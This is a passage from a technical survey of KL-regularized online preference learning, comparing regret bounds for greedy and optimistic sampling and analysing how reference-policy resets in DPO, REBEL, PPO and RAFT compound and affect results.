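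$$\frac{e^{2/\eta}}{t}\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

in round $t$, which is the $1/t$ rate needed above. The regret is of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\eta}}{\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

A factor $\log T$ has replaced $d_E$. For linear rewards, this removes one factor of $d$. The other remains inside $\log N$.

Because the second response comes from $\pi_0$, a small change to the argument halves the exponent, with all the exploration coming from that response. For any first response, the average squared difference between its error and that of a random second response is at least the variance of the error under $\pi_0$. The data therefore bound this variance directly by a constant times $\log(NT/\delta)/t$. Moving from $\pi_0$ to the policies $\pi_s$ in the exact formula introduces a factor of only $e^{1/\eta}$, which at $\eta=0.1$ is about 22,000 instead of 490 million.

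Even the smaller exponential is a worst case over reference policies. If every response has a reference probability of at least 1%, no policy can make a response more than 100 times as likely, so the factor is at most 100 however small $\eta$ is. This doesn't help with language models, because individual texts are far too improbable. With linear rewards, however, coverage of the feature directions is enough, and the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues (2024), which assumes such coverage, has no exponential factor in $1/\eta$.

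The table gives the regret bounds in terms of the KL weight $\eta$, without constants.

| Learner | Feedback | Regret bound | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (Zhao and colleagues (2025)) | numerical rewards | $\frac{d_E}{\eta}\log(NT)$ | loss in $J$ |
| Greedy, second response from $\pi_0$ (Wu and colleagues) | comparisons | $\frac{e^{2/\eta}d_E}{\eta}\log(NT)$ | loss in $J$ of the first policy |
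| Greedy, both responses from the current policy (Kang) | comparisons | bounded in $T$, given a margin | reward lost by the top-ranked response |
| Greedy, second response from $\pi_0$ (Wang and colleagues) | comparisons | $\frac{e^{2/\eta}}{\eta}\log T\log(NT)$ | loss in $J$ of the first policy |
| Optimistic (Wang and colleagues) | comparisons | $\min\{\frac{d_E}{\eta},\sqrt{d_ET}\}$, up to logarithms | loss in $J$ of the first policy |

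### Where optimism has the better bound

The last row supplies the optimistic counterpart for comparisons. Greedy sampling has the better bound when

$$e^{2/\eta}\log T\ \lesssim\ d_E .$$

For linear rewards, with $d_E$ of order $d\log T$, the logarithms cancel and the crossover is near $\eta=2/\log d$. This is about 0.87 for $d=10$ and 0.24 for $d=4096$. With the exponent $1/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$, the crossover falls to about 0.43 and 0.12. At $\eta=0.1$, optimism has the better bound in all four cases.

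As $\eta$ shrinks, the optimistic bound grows until it reaches the usual $\sqrt{d_ET}$ of problems without a penalty. For $d=10$ and a million comparisons, ignoring logarithms, it stops growing once $\eta$ falls below about 0.003.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a learner may do much better than its bound. Greedy sampling also does not require computing a bonus.

### Small simulations

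In the simulations, greedy sampling works well under a strong penalty, but results differ on whether it beats optimism there. Wu and colleagues used linear rewards with five-dimensional prompts and six fixed responses. At $\eta=1$, greedy sampling and optimism with two small bonuses had very similar regret curves, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also converged at $\eta=1/2$ and $\eta=1/3$.

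Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range, from $\eta=2$ down to $\eta=0.0005$, in a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. The learners observed numerical rewards for 5,000 rounds, and results were averaged over ten runs. Under strong and moderate penalties, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB. As the penalty weakened, the greedy learner sometimes stayed with a poor response, and KL-UCB eventually did better. The size of the bonus may explain why the two papers differ at $\eta=1$, since a bonus larger than necessary wastes samples.

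Kang reused the six-response setup with $\eta$ equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Over 50 runs, the loss from choosing the top-ranked response fell almost to zero before round 100, and the cumulative loss then leveled off. The test problem was favorable because Kang searched through random problems until one had a margin of at least 0.2 for every prompt. The fitted class still violated the margin condition.

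In Kang's setup, the reference policy is uniform and produces each of the six responses a sixth of the time. Greedy sampling fails when there is a good response that the reference policy almost never produces, which cannot happen in this setup.

### From single comparisons to batches

All the regret bounds in the table assume that the learner updates after every observation. The argument of Wang and colleagues carries over to batches almost unchanged, because its error bound holds for any sequence of sampling policies, including one that changes only every $m$ comparisons. After $n$ comparisons in total, the greedy policy's suboptimality is of order

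$$\frac{e^{2/\eta}}{\eta\,n}\,\log\frac{Nn}{\delta},$$

however the learner divides them into batches. Apart from the first batch, which comes from the starting policy, the batches together add only a logarithm of their number to the regret.

The proofs based on the eluder dimension need more care because they rely on uncertainty falling after each observation. A batched learner may sample the same uncertain direction $m$ times before it updates. For linear rewards, this adds up to about $dm$ to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, as in the earlier bound for equal batches.

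### A rare good response

The two-response problem of Xie and colleagues, mentioned earlier, proves that learning without deliberate exploration sometimes requires exponentially many samples. This happens, for example, when the responses have rewards 1 and 0 and the reference policy chooses the better one with probability $p=e^{-1/(8\eta)}$.

If both responses in a pair are copies of the worse one, either label has probability 1/2 whatever the reward. While the learner has seen only such pairs, all candidate rewards fit equally well, and nothing moves its policy away from $\pi_0$. After $1/(2p)=\tfrac12e^{1/(8\eta)}$ comparisons, the probability that the better response has never appeared is still about 37%. Until it appears, the policy's suboptimality is close to 7/8 when $\eta$ is small.

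At $\eta=0.1$, the same formula gives $p=0.29$, and the learner finds the better response almost at once. A rarer response is harder to find, but missing it also matters less, because the penalty limits how much a policy can gain by raising a very small probability. With $p=0.00016$, the learner may see nothing useful for about 3,000 comparisons while losing 0.15 in $J$. With $p$ equal to one in a million, the best policy is only about 0.002 better than the reference. In this two-response problem, greedy sampling at $\eta=0.1$ can therefore waste thousands of comparisons, but not the hundreds of millions that the factor $e^{2/\eta}$ suggests.

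More generally, a loss of about $\epsilon$ can persist for roughly $\tfrac12e^{(1-\epsilon)/\eta}$ comparisons. So if the improved greedy bound must hold for every reference policy, its exponent $1/\eta$ is nearly the best possible for small $\epsilon$.

### Which learners the lower bound covers

Xie and colleagues state the result for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and adds no exploration bonus. They note that the proof also covers iterative DPO, which collects large batches, and offline DPO on pairs from $\pi_0$. For batches, the result depends on the total number of comparisons, since a first batch much larger than $1/p$ would almost certainly contain the better response. The analysis of on-policy DPO requires a large first batch for the same reason.

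The mechanism also applies to the greedy algorithm that draws its second response from the reference policy $\pi_0$, because the current policy is the same as $\pi_0$ until the better response appears. It applies to Option I of GSHF without offline data as well. Fresh samples from the current policy do not solve the problem. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from the more familiar weakness of offline DPO, whose data come from an outdated policy.

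The bound does not cover learners that deliberately raise the probability of untested responses. In the same example, the uncertainty-maximizing enhancer of GSHF is the Gibbs policy computed with a reward of 1 for the rare response, which multiplies the odds of this response by $e^{1/\eta}$. At $\eta=0.05$, its probability rises from 8% to nearly 100%, so when the main agent gives the worse response in the first batch, it is almost always compared with the better one. This is why the guarantee of $d^2/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons can hold without a coverage assumption or an exponential factor in $1/\eta$. The optimistic bonus of KL-UCB has a similar effect because it treats an untested response as possibly the best one.

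## Keeping or updating the reference policy

The guarantees for $J$ described so far assume the reference policy stays at $\pi_0$ in every round. Many developers instead replace it with the latest policy between rounds, a step called a reference reset. If the learner solves each round exactly, repeated resets have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. The theoretical case for resets is that training by gradient steps can stall under a fixed reference.

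### Sampler, starting point and anchor

At the start of each round, a developer chooses which policy samples the responses, which weights training starts from, and which policy is the reference in the KL penalty. In GSHF, the main agent and the enhancer sample the responses, and $\pi_0$ is the reference. The starting weights don't matter there because the theory assumes an exact solver.

In practice a developer can set each of these separately. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports DPO runs in which the anchor was a stronger model than the one being trained. A model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B did best with a newer Mistral model as the anchor. The same anchor did not improve a model fine-tuned from Tulu-2-7B, which did best with Llama 3 as the anchor.

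In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated DPO. The preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. When each cycle used the previous checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference policy, the trait often grew from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme level. When each cycle used the original model for both, the trait mostly did not grow. Because the two setups differ in both starting weights and reference policy, either or both could explain the difference.

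### Why resets compound

Suppose the reward $r$ stays the same and the learner solves every round exactly. With resets, round $t$ gives

$$\pi_t(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{t-1}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\eta}.$$

Each round multiplies in the same factor again, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,a)/\eta}.$$

This is the Gibbs policy for the original reference with KL weight $\eta/T$. If the reference were fixed, the learner would get the same Gibbs policy, with weight $\eta$, in every round.

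For example, take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, where the better one has probability 0.1 under $\pi_0$, and let $\eta=1$. The table shows the policy after several updates, each anchored to the previous policy. The KL penalty in $J$ is still measured from $\pi_0$. The last column gives the probability that the better response wins, as implied by the policy's log-probability ratios to $\pi_0$.

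| Updates with resets | Probability of the better response | $J$ | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 (same as a fixed reference) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.94 | −1.02 | 99.3% |

The true win rate is 73%, which the first update matches exactly. From the second update on, the policy earns more reward but has a lower $J$ than the starting model.

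In DPO, compounding happens because the policy learns the same preference again after a reset. After one exact round, the policy's implied win rate for the better response is 73%. New labels match this rate on average, so the average gradient is zero under a fixed reference. After a reset, all log-probability ratios to the new reference are zero, so the implied win rate returns to 50%. The better response still wins 73% of the time in the labels, so training raises its probability again.

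*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) treats small gradients under a fixed reference as a problem that resetting the reference corrects. Small gradients can slow training on a pair that the model has not yet learned properly. But with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, the average gradient is also zero when the fit is correct.

A developer can cancel the compounding by multiplying the KL weight by the number of rounds. With resets, $T$ updates at weight $T\eta$ end at the Gibbs policy for weight $\eta$. In the example, five updates at weight 5 raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.23 in small steps.

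### When the reward estimate changes

In the actual loop, the learner has a new estimate $\hat r_t$ in each round. With resets, the estimates add up in the exponent:

$$\pi_T(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\hat r_t(x,a)\Big).$$

This is the Gibbs policy of the average estimate with KL weight $\eta/T$. For linear rewards, averaging the estimates is the same as averaging their parameters. Under a fixed reference, the policy depends only on the latest estimate, so a correction takes full effect immediately.

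Suppose that in the example the first batch leads the learner to estimate the reward difference as $-1$ instead of $1$, and all later estimates are correct. With a fixed reference, the policy reaches the correct probability of 0.23 in the second round. With resets, the first update cancels one of the later ones, so after five rounds the probability is 0.69, the same as after three correct rounds.

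*TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that a reset carries the effect of noisy preferences into the next objective, where it may grow. In the formula above, an error from a single round stays in the exponent but does not grow. Independent errors of similar size partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt T$ while the true reward's contribution grows like $T$. An error that recurs in every round, such as a bias in the annotator, grows as fast as the true reward. If the learner pools its data, successive estimates share much of their error, so less of it cancels.

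Resets also weaken the exploration that the KL penalty provides. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy trained against a fixed reference gives each response at least $e^{-1/\eta}$ times its original probability. After $T$ resets, this lower bound falls to $e^{-T/\eta}$. For $\eta=1$ and $T=5$, the bound drops from 37% to 0.7% of the original probability. The proofs for greedy sampling that use these probability ratios to compare policies would have to replace $e^{2/\eta}$ with $e^{2T/\eta}$, so their bounds do not carry over to a loop with many resets.

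### The case for a fixed reference

Xiong and colleagues keep $\pi_0$ as the reference because they want to maximize $J$. They contrast this with Hoang Tran's concurrent version of iterative DPO, which uses the last iterate as the reference. They think that design resembles classic policy-gradient algorithms, which maximize the reward without a penalty.

Kim and colleagues make the stronger objection that resets produce a degenerate policy. Their example is REBEL, a method that learns from numerical rewards. In each round it samples two responses from the current policy $\pi_t$ and minimizes the average of

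$$\Big(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^1\mid x)}{\pi_t(a^1\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^2\mid x)}{\pi_t(a^2\mid x)}-\big[r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The denominators contain $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi_0$, so exact solutions compound from round to round. As the number of rounds grows, the policy's probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward, and its implied win rates go to 0 or 1. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities under $\pi_0$. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against anchoring on-policy DPO to the previous policy.

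The objection is decisive for a developer who wants the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes $J$. It matters less for tasks such as mathematics, where an automatic check of the answer gives the reward and the aim is to always produce a correct answer. With a learned reward, a response may score highest because of an estimation error, and nothing limits the damage once the policy has collapsed onto that response.

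### How gradient ascent can lose the best response

The case for resets comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study what happens when a learner improves the policy by gradient steps, and they measure how easily a policy finds the best response by

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right].$$

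For a single prompt, this is the expected number of draws until a best response appears. It differs from the feature-based coverage coefficients in earlier sections. Let $C_0$ be its value for the starting model.

One might expect any method that increases the average reward to make the best response more likely. Plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, need not do so. If each response $a$ has its own parameter $\theta_a$ and $\pi(a)\propto e^{\theta_a}$, the gradient for that parameter is

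$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\text{average reward}\big).$$

A common response that is better than average can therefore have a larger gradient than a rarer one with a higher reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2, a second has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and thousands of responses with reward 0 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.74, and the gradients for the first two responses are 0.052 and 0.096. After normalization, a step with learning rate 0.2 raises the second response's probability by about 0.6% of its value and lowers the best response's by about 0.3%, even though the average reward rises. As the best response becomes rarer, its gradient also shrinks.

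An exact Gibbs update does not have this problem, because it multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. With $\eta=1$, it would raise the best response's probability from 0.20 to 0.24.

Huang and colleagues prove that this loss of coverage can become extreme. For every $\epsilon\le1/64$, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and $C_0\le6$. REINFORCE starts from $\pi_0$, uses exact gradients and has a learning rate $\alpha\le1/5$. They allow any KL weight, including zero, with $\pi_0$ as the fixed anchor. If the policy eventually comes within $\epsilon$ of the maximum reward and stays there, then the number of steps is at least of order

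$$\frac{C_{\pi_t}}{\alpha\sqrt\epsilon},\qquad C_{\pi_t}=e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt\epsilon)},$$

for some policy $\pi_t$ along the way. The notation $\Theta(1/\sqrt\epsilon)$ means that the exponent is between two constant multiples of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. In the same problem, a learner that only sampled from $\pi_0$ would see the best response about once in six draws.

A penalty toward $\pi_0$ cannot prevent this. The policy can come within $\epsilon$ of the maximum reward only if the KL weight is of order $\epsilon$ or smaller. At that weight, the penalty starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has become exponentially bad.

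### Mirror descent with resets

Huang and colleagues' remedy is Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Mirror descent is an optimization method that penalizes each step's distance from the current point. Here, the learner approximately solves a KL-regularized problem at each step with the latest policy as the reference, then uses the resulting policy as the next reference.

If every step is exact, the compounding formula gives the convergence rate. The policy $\pi_T$ maximizes reward minus $\eta/T$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. Compare it with the policy that samples from $\pi_0$ but keeps only best responses, which earns the maximum reward. For each prompt, its divergence from $\pi_0$ is the logarithm of one over the probability that $\pi_0$ gives to the best responses. Averaging over prompts gives

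$$\text{maximum reward}-\mathbb{E}[r^*\text{ under }\pi_T]\ \le\ \frac{\eta\log C_0}{T}.$$

In the two-response example, $C_0=10$, so the bound after five updates is 0.46. The actual loss is 0.06.

Their main theorem extends this to approximate steps. Suppose that in every round the KL divergence from the learned policy to the exact solution is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_0\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

Then the final loss is at most $\eta\log(2C_0)/T$, and for at least a fraction $1-1/(2\sqrt{\log(eT)})$ of the prompts, every policy along the way produces a best response at least half as often as $\pi_0$ does. This theorem holds for any type of policy, but the divergence in each round must be very small. For $\eta=1$, $C_0=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the learner needs 300 rounds with a divergence below about $3\times10^{-9}$ in each, and coverage is guaranteed for 81% of the prompts.

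To show that real algorithms can meet such a tolerance, Huang and colleagues mostly assume softmax-linear policies. These have the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\propto e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle}$ with fixed features, and the reward is linear in the same features. The starting model must also have this form. The table omits logarithmic factors from their rates and inverts their KL parameter to match the convention here. $B$ is the largest feature norm times the norm of the reward parameter.

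| Algorithm with resets | KL weight in each round | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | $B$ | $C_0B^3/\epsilon^3$ | $d\,C_0B^3/\epsilon^3$ |
| REBEL with both responses from the current policy | $2B/\log(2C_0)$ | $C_0B^3/\epsilon^3$ | $C_0B^3/\epsilon^3$ |
| Squared loss with the mean reward as baseline, as for the Kimi models | $C_0^{1/4}B^{3/2}/\sqrt\epsilon$ | $C_0^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\epsilon^{7/2}$ | $d\,C_0^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\epsilon^{7/2}$ |

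The proofs use strong regularization toward a nearby anchor policy. For PPO with weight $B$, the probability of any response changes by a factor of at most $e^8$ within a round, so the gradient cannot vanish as it does for REINFORCE. The analysis still works if the learner draws new responses after every gradient step, as long as the anchor is fixed for the whole round, so the anchor's role is separate from the sampler's.

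PPO with resets has a clear advantage over REINFORCE only for small $\epsilon$. If every unspecified constant is 1 and $\alpha=1/5$, the lower bound for REINFORCE is about 1.1 million steps at $\epsilon=0.01$ and $9\times10^{15}$ at $\epsilon=0.001$. The corresponding bounds for PPO with resets, leaving out $C_0B^3$ and logarithms, are 1 million and 1 billion.

### Different objectives and different solvers

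Xiong et al. and Kim et al. want the policy that maximizes $J$ for a given $\eta$. Huang et al. want the maximum reward and use the KL penalty only to make the optimization easier. In the example, the policy with probability 0.94 earns nearly the maximum reward, but its $J$ is lower than the starting model's.

Their assumptions about the solver differ too. With an exact solver, resets are unnecessary even for maximizing plain reward, because by the bound above with $T=1$, a single update with a KL weight of $\epsilon/\log C_0$ comes within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. Huang and colleagues show that gradient ascent may not reach that solution in a reasonable time. Their lower bound implies little about gradient ascent on $J$ with a substantial $\eta$, because the policy that maximizes $J$ then usually has a reward more than $\epsilon$ below the maximum.

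Huang and colleagues' theorem does not establish their further claim that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse. They base the claim on a squared-loss version of online DPO that has the same solution as the regularized objective. But the theorem describes the path of gradient ascent on expected reward, and another loss with the same solution can have a different path. Kim and colleagues point out that the DPO loss is convex in the parameters for softmax-linear policies, so standard methods can minimize it efficiently in each round. A batch can still be uninformative if the sampling policy rarely produces the best response.

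Their learner also observes the reward of each response, whereas the learner in the batch protocol observes only noisy comparisons. Their results therefore apply most directly to policy training within a round, where a fitted reward model scores the responses. The 300 rounds in the calculation above would be rounds of text generation and require no new human labels.

A developer could therefore combine the approaches by training the policy within each labelling round in $T$ short stages, with resets and a KL weight of $T\eta$, then returning the anchor to $\pi_0$ for the next round. If each stage is solved exactly, the result is the Gibbs policy that Xiong and colleagues' theory requires. Huang and colleagues' theorems bound the loss in plain reward, so they do not bound how far the result of approximate stages would be from that policy.

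### Partial resets

Kim and colleagues propose a correction for developers who want to anchor to the latest policy without drifting to the maximum-reward response. Before each update, the learner subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed:

$$\hat r_t(x,a)=r(x,a)-\eta_c\log\frac{\pi_t(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

They call this reward calibration, with calibration level $\eta_c$. If $\eta_c=\eta$ and the solutions are exact, it gives the same policy as a fixed reference.

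For smaller $\eta_c$, the compounding formula shows where the policy ends up. Write $\pi_t\propto\pi_0e^{s_tr}$. An exact update gives

$$s_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{\eta_c}{\eta}\Big)s_t+\frac1\eta ,$$

which converges to $s=1/\eta_c$. The calibration level thus determines the final policy, which is the Gibbs policy for weight $\eta_c$, while $\eta$ determines how large the steps are. In the example with $\eta=1$ and $\eta_c=0.5$, the probability of the better response goes from 0.10 to 0.23, then 0.33, and levels off at 0.45.

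Another compromise is to move the reference only part of the way. Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), a method by Gorbatovski and colleagues, has a hard version that replaces the reference periodically and a soft version that interpolates its parameters, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the soft update as

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\ \leftarrow\ \alpha\,\pi_t+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

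applied every fixed number of gradient steps.

This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. For softmax-linear policies, interpolating the parameters adds $\alpha/\eta$ to the reference's exponent after each exact round. After $T$ rounds, the policy's exponent is $(1+\alpha(T-1))/\eta$, which grows without limit. In the example, after five rounds, the better response has a probability of 0.69 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.31 with $\alpha=0.1$.

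If the developer always mixes the latest policy with the original $\pi_0$ instead of the previous reference, the exponent converges to $1/((1-\alpha)\eta)$. This is equivalent to reward calibration with $\eta_c=(1-\alpha)\eta$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the probability again levels off at 0.45. These values are only a guide for neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not generally mix the policies in this way.

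### Measured effects of resets

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalence between resets and a smaller KL weight in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained once on comparisons between responses from the starting model. They used a larger "gold" reward model to judge the results. Most runs used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives win rates (%) against the reference summaries.

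| Model | DPO | DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped GRPO by 8 to 16 points in three of four cases and made little difference to DPO.

A smaller KL weight did not reproduce the gain from resets. On Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reference at weight 0.06 with resets at weight 0.3. The two should match after five rounds according to the compounding formula. The reward model's scores were similar at that point, but the gold model's scores were clearly higher with resets. They also tried keeping $\pi_0$ as the anchor and lowering the weight to $\eta/t$ in round $t$, for which the exact solution in every round is the same as with resets. This worked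 better than a constant weight but worse than resets.

Two training paths with the same theoretical endpoint thus produced different policies. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this happens because long training between resets leads the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model is more accurate. Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't capture this benefit because it leaves out errors in the reward model.

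The gain did not carry over to a second task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, win rates with resets were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline for the middle size with two other seeds. The win rate with resets was 2.8 points lower in one repetition and 3.9 points higher in the other, which had the most accurate reward model.

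Resetting the reference policy helped more in iterative DPO for mathematics. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports three rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that could run code. Each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. The paper's theory keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference, but its main experiments update it.

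| Gemma model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Round 2, updated reference | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Round 3, updated reference | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Final model, fixed reference | 79.9 | 48.0 |

In the first round, the reference is the starting model whether or not it is updated later. If both runs had the same first round, the later rounds made the fixed-reference model worse, which should not happen with an exact solver and more data. The benchmarks also count only correct answers, so they measure something closer to plain reward than to $J$.

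Kim and colleagues tested their prediction that REBEL would degrade. They trained the Llama 3 chat model from their DPO experiments for five rounds, with and without reward calibration. The length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| REBEL with calibration | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

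As predicted, REBEL peaked in the third round while the calibrated version kept improving. However, REBEL's decline was less than one point, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs. Compounding is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. REBEL's KL weight in the first round was one in a million, and an exact update at that weight would already put almost all probability on the top response, so training evidently stopped far short of the exact solution. On-policy DPO with a fixed reference scored higher than either version after only three rounds.

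Long reinforcement-learning runs for reasoning give a more practical reason to update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and made the policy updates smaller. The developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reset the optimizer state each time. Huang and colleagues cite a similar observation from ProRL, a related project on prolonged training, as support for their theory. In the exact model, updates are expected to shrink as the policy approaches the optimum of $J$, and resetting the reference then changes the objective by allowing the policy to move further from $\pi_0$.

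## Running the loop with DPO and rejection sampling

Developers training a language model cannot compute the exact Gibbs policy or the uncertainty norm that GSHF needs, so Xiong and colleagues replace each step with an existing method. The loop works well in experiments, but their theorem no longer applies to it.

### Substitutes for the idealized steps

| Step in the theory | Substitute for a language model |
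|---|---|
| Fit the reward and compute its Gibbs policy | DPO on all comparisons so far, or a reward model followed by PPO |
| Compute the uncertainty norm | Disagreement among several reward models |
| Find the enhancer that maximizes uncertainty | Another checkpoint, another sampling temperature, or the best of $n$ responses |
| Keep the best round | A validation set, as in the theory |

The equivalence of DPO and reward fitting assumes that the loss is minimized exactly, but Xiong and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons usually did not have the highest true reward. The best checkpoint could come after two or three passes through the data.

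For uncertainty, they point to earlier work on ensembles. A developer trains five reward models $r_1,\dots,r_5$ independently and subtracts a multiple $c$ of their variance from their mean $\bar r$:

$$\hat r(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)-\frac c5\sum_{i=1}^5\big(r_i(x,a)-\bar r(x,a)\big)^2 .$$

The models' scores tend to differ where data are scarce, but the true reward is not guaranteed to lie within their range. The scores can also differ in the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, which comparisons cannot determine. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference response would remove that part, much as the vector $\nu$ does in the linear theory.

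A pessimistic learner can build such an uncertainty estimate $\Gamma$ into DPO as a margin. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^w\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^l\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l\mid x)}+\Gamma(x,a^w)-\Gamma(x,a^l)\right).$$

If the winner is more uncertain than the loser, the margin already accounts for part of the preference, and training raises the winner's probability less. Xiong and colleagues derive this loss but test neither the margin nor the ensemble.

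Some substitutes for the enhancer take less compute. Anthropic compared models from different training steps, and Meta varied the sampling temperature. A third option is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the main agent and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

One can calculate how far best-of-$n$ moves from the main agent. Suppose no two responses tie, and let $u$ be the share of the main agent's responses that score below a given response. For a random response from the main agent, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is

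$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound for discrete outputs such as text. The expression is about 1.2 for $n=8$, so the KL penalty lowers the regularized value by at most 0.12 at $\eta=0.1$.

### What the theorem no longer covers

Best-of-$n$ can explore poorly even when its divergence is small, because it favors high scores, while the ideal enhancer favors directions that the data have not tested. In the earlier example with three responses of equal estimated reward, the ideal enhancer picks the poorly tested one. Under best-of-$n$ with the estimated reward, all three tie, so it samples responses just as the main agent does.

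Best-of-$n$ also cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely. If a response has probability one in a million, best-of-8 raises that to at most eight in a million, while the uncertainty-maximizing enhancer can multiply its odds by about 22,000 at $\eta=0.1$. As data accumulate, the constraint in GSHF moves the enhancer closer to the main agent, but best-of-8 stays about as far away as before.

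The proof of the two-policy guarantee breaks at the step that replaces the unknown optimal policy with the enhancer. That step requires the enhancer's uncertainty to be at least as large as that of $\pi^*$, which none of these heuristics ensures. The log-determinant argument also fails, because it relies on a single matrix that grows from round to round, which a network with changing features does not have. The decomposition of the suboptimality still holds for any estimated reward. The bounds for greedy sampling need no enhancer, so they are closer to the practical loop, but they too assume an exact Gibbs policy.

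### Fresh labels and labels from a fixed reward

Practical methods also differ in whether they collect fresh labels from the true source of preferences, which is how Xiong and colleagues define online learning. RAFT and RSO, explained below, instead train a reward model once and use it to label all later responses, as PPO with a fixed reward does. Xiong and colleagues call these labels pseudo-labels.

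In the exact linear model, pseudo-labels add no information about the true reward, yet methods that use them often beat DPO. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a network needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge responses than to learn to write good ones. If so, the benefit comes from imperfect generalization and imperfect training, which the linear theory leaves out.

Pseudo-labels often lack randomness too, because the higher-scoring response always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 0.5 should win only 62% of the time. If it wins every time, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses. The final policy then depends on the learning rate and the stopping time as well as on $\eta$.

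### RAFT

The simplest of these methods is reward-ranked fine-tuning, or *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2023). In each round, the developer samples $K$ responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on the selected responses as if they were example answers. The next round starts from the fine-tuned model. Because sampling, scoring and training are separate steps, the developer needs to load only one model at a time.

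The best of $K$ responses has a percentile below $u$ with probability $u^K$. If fine-tuning imitated the selected responses perfectly, this probability would be $u^{K^T}$ after $T$ rounds. Three rounds with $K=8$ would then be equivalent to taking the best of 512 responses from the starting model, with a KL divergence of at most 5.2. Further rounds would push the policy toward the single highest-scoring response, which maximizes plain reward, the objective stated by Dong and colleagues (2023). They also give the option of including a penalty by ranking responses by $r-\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ instead of $r$.

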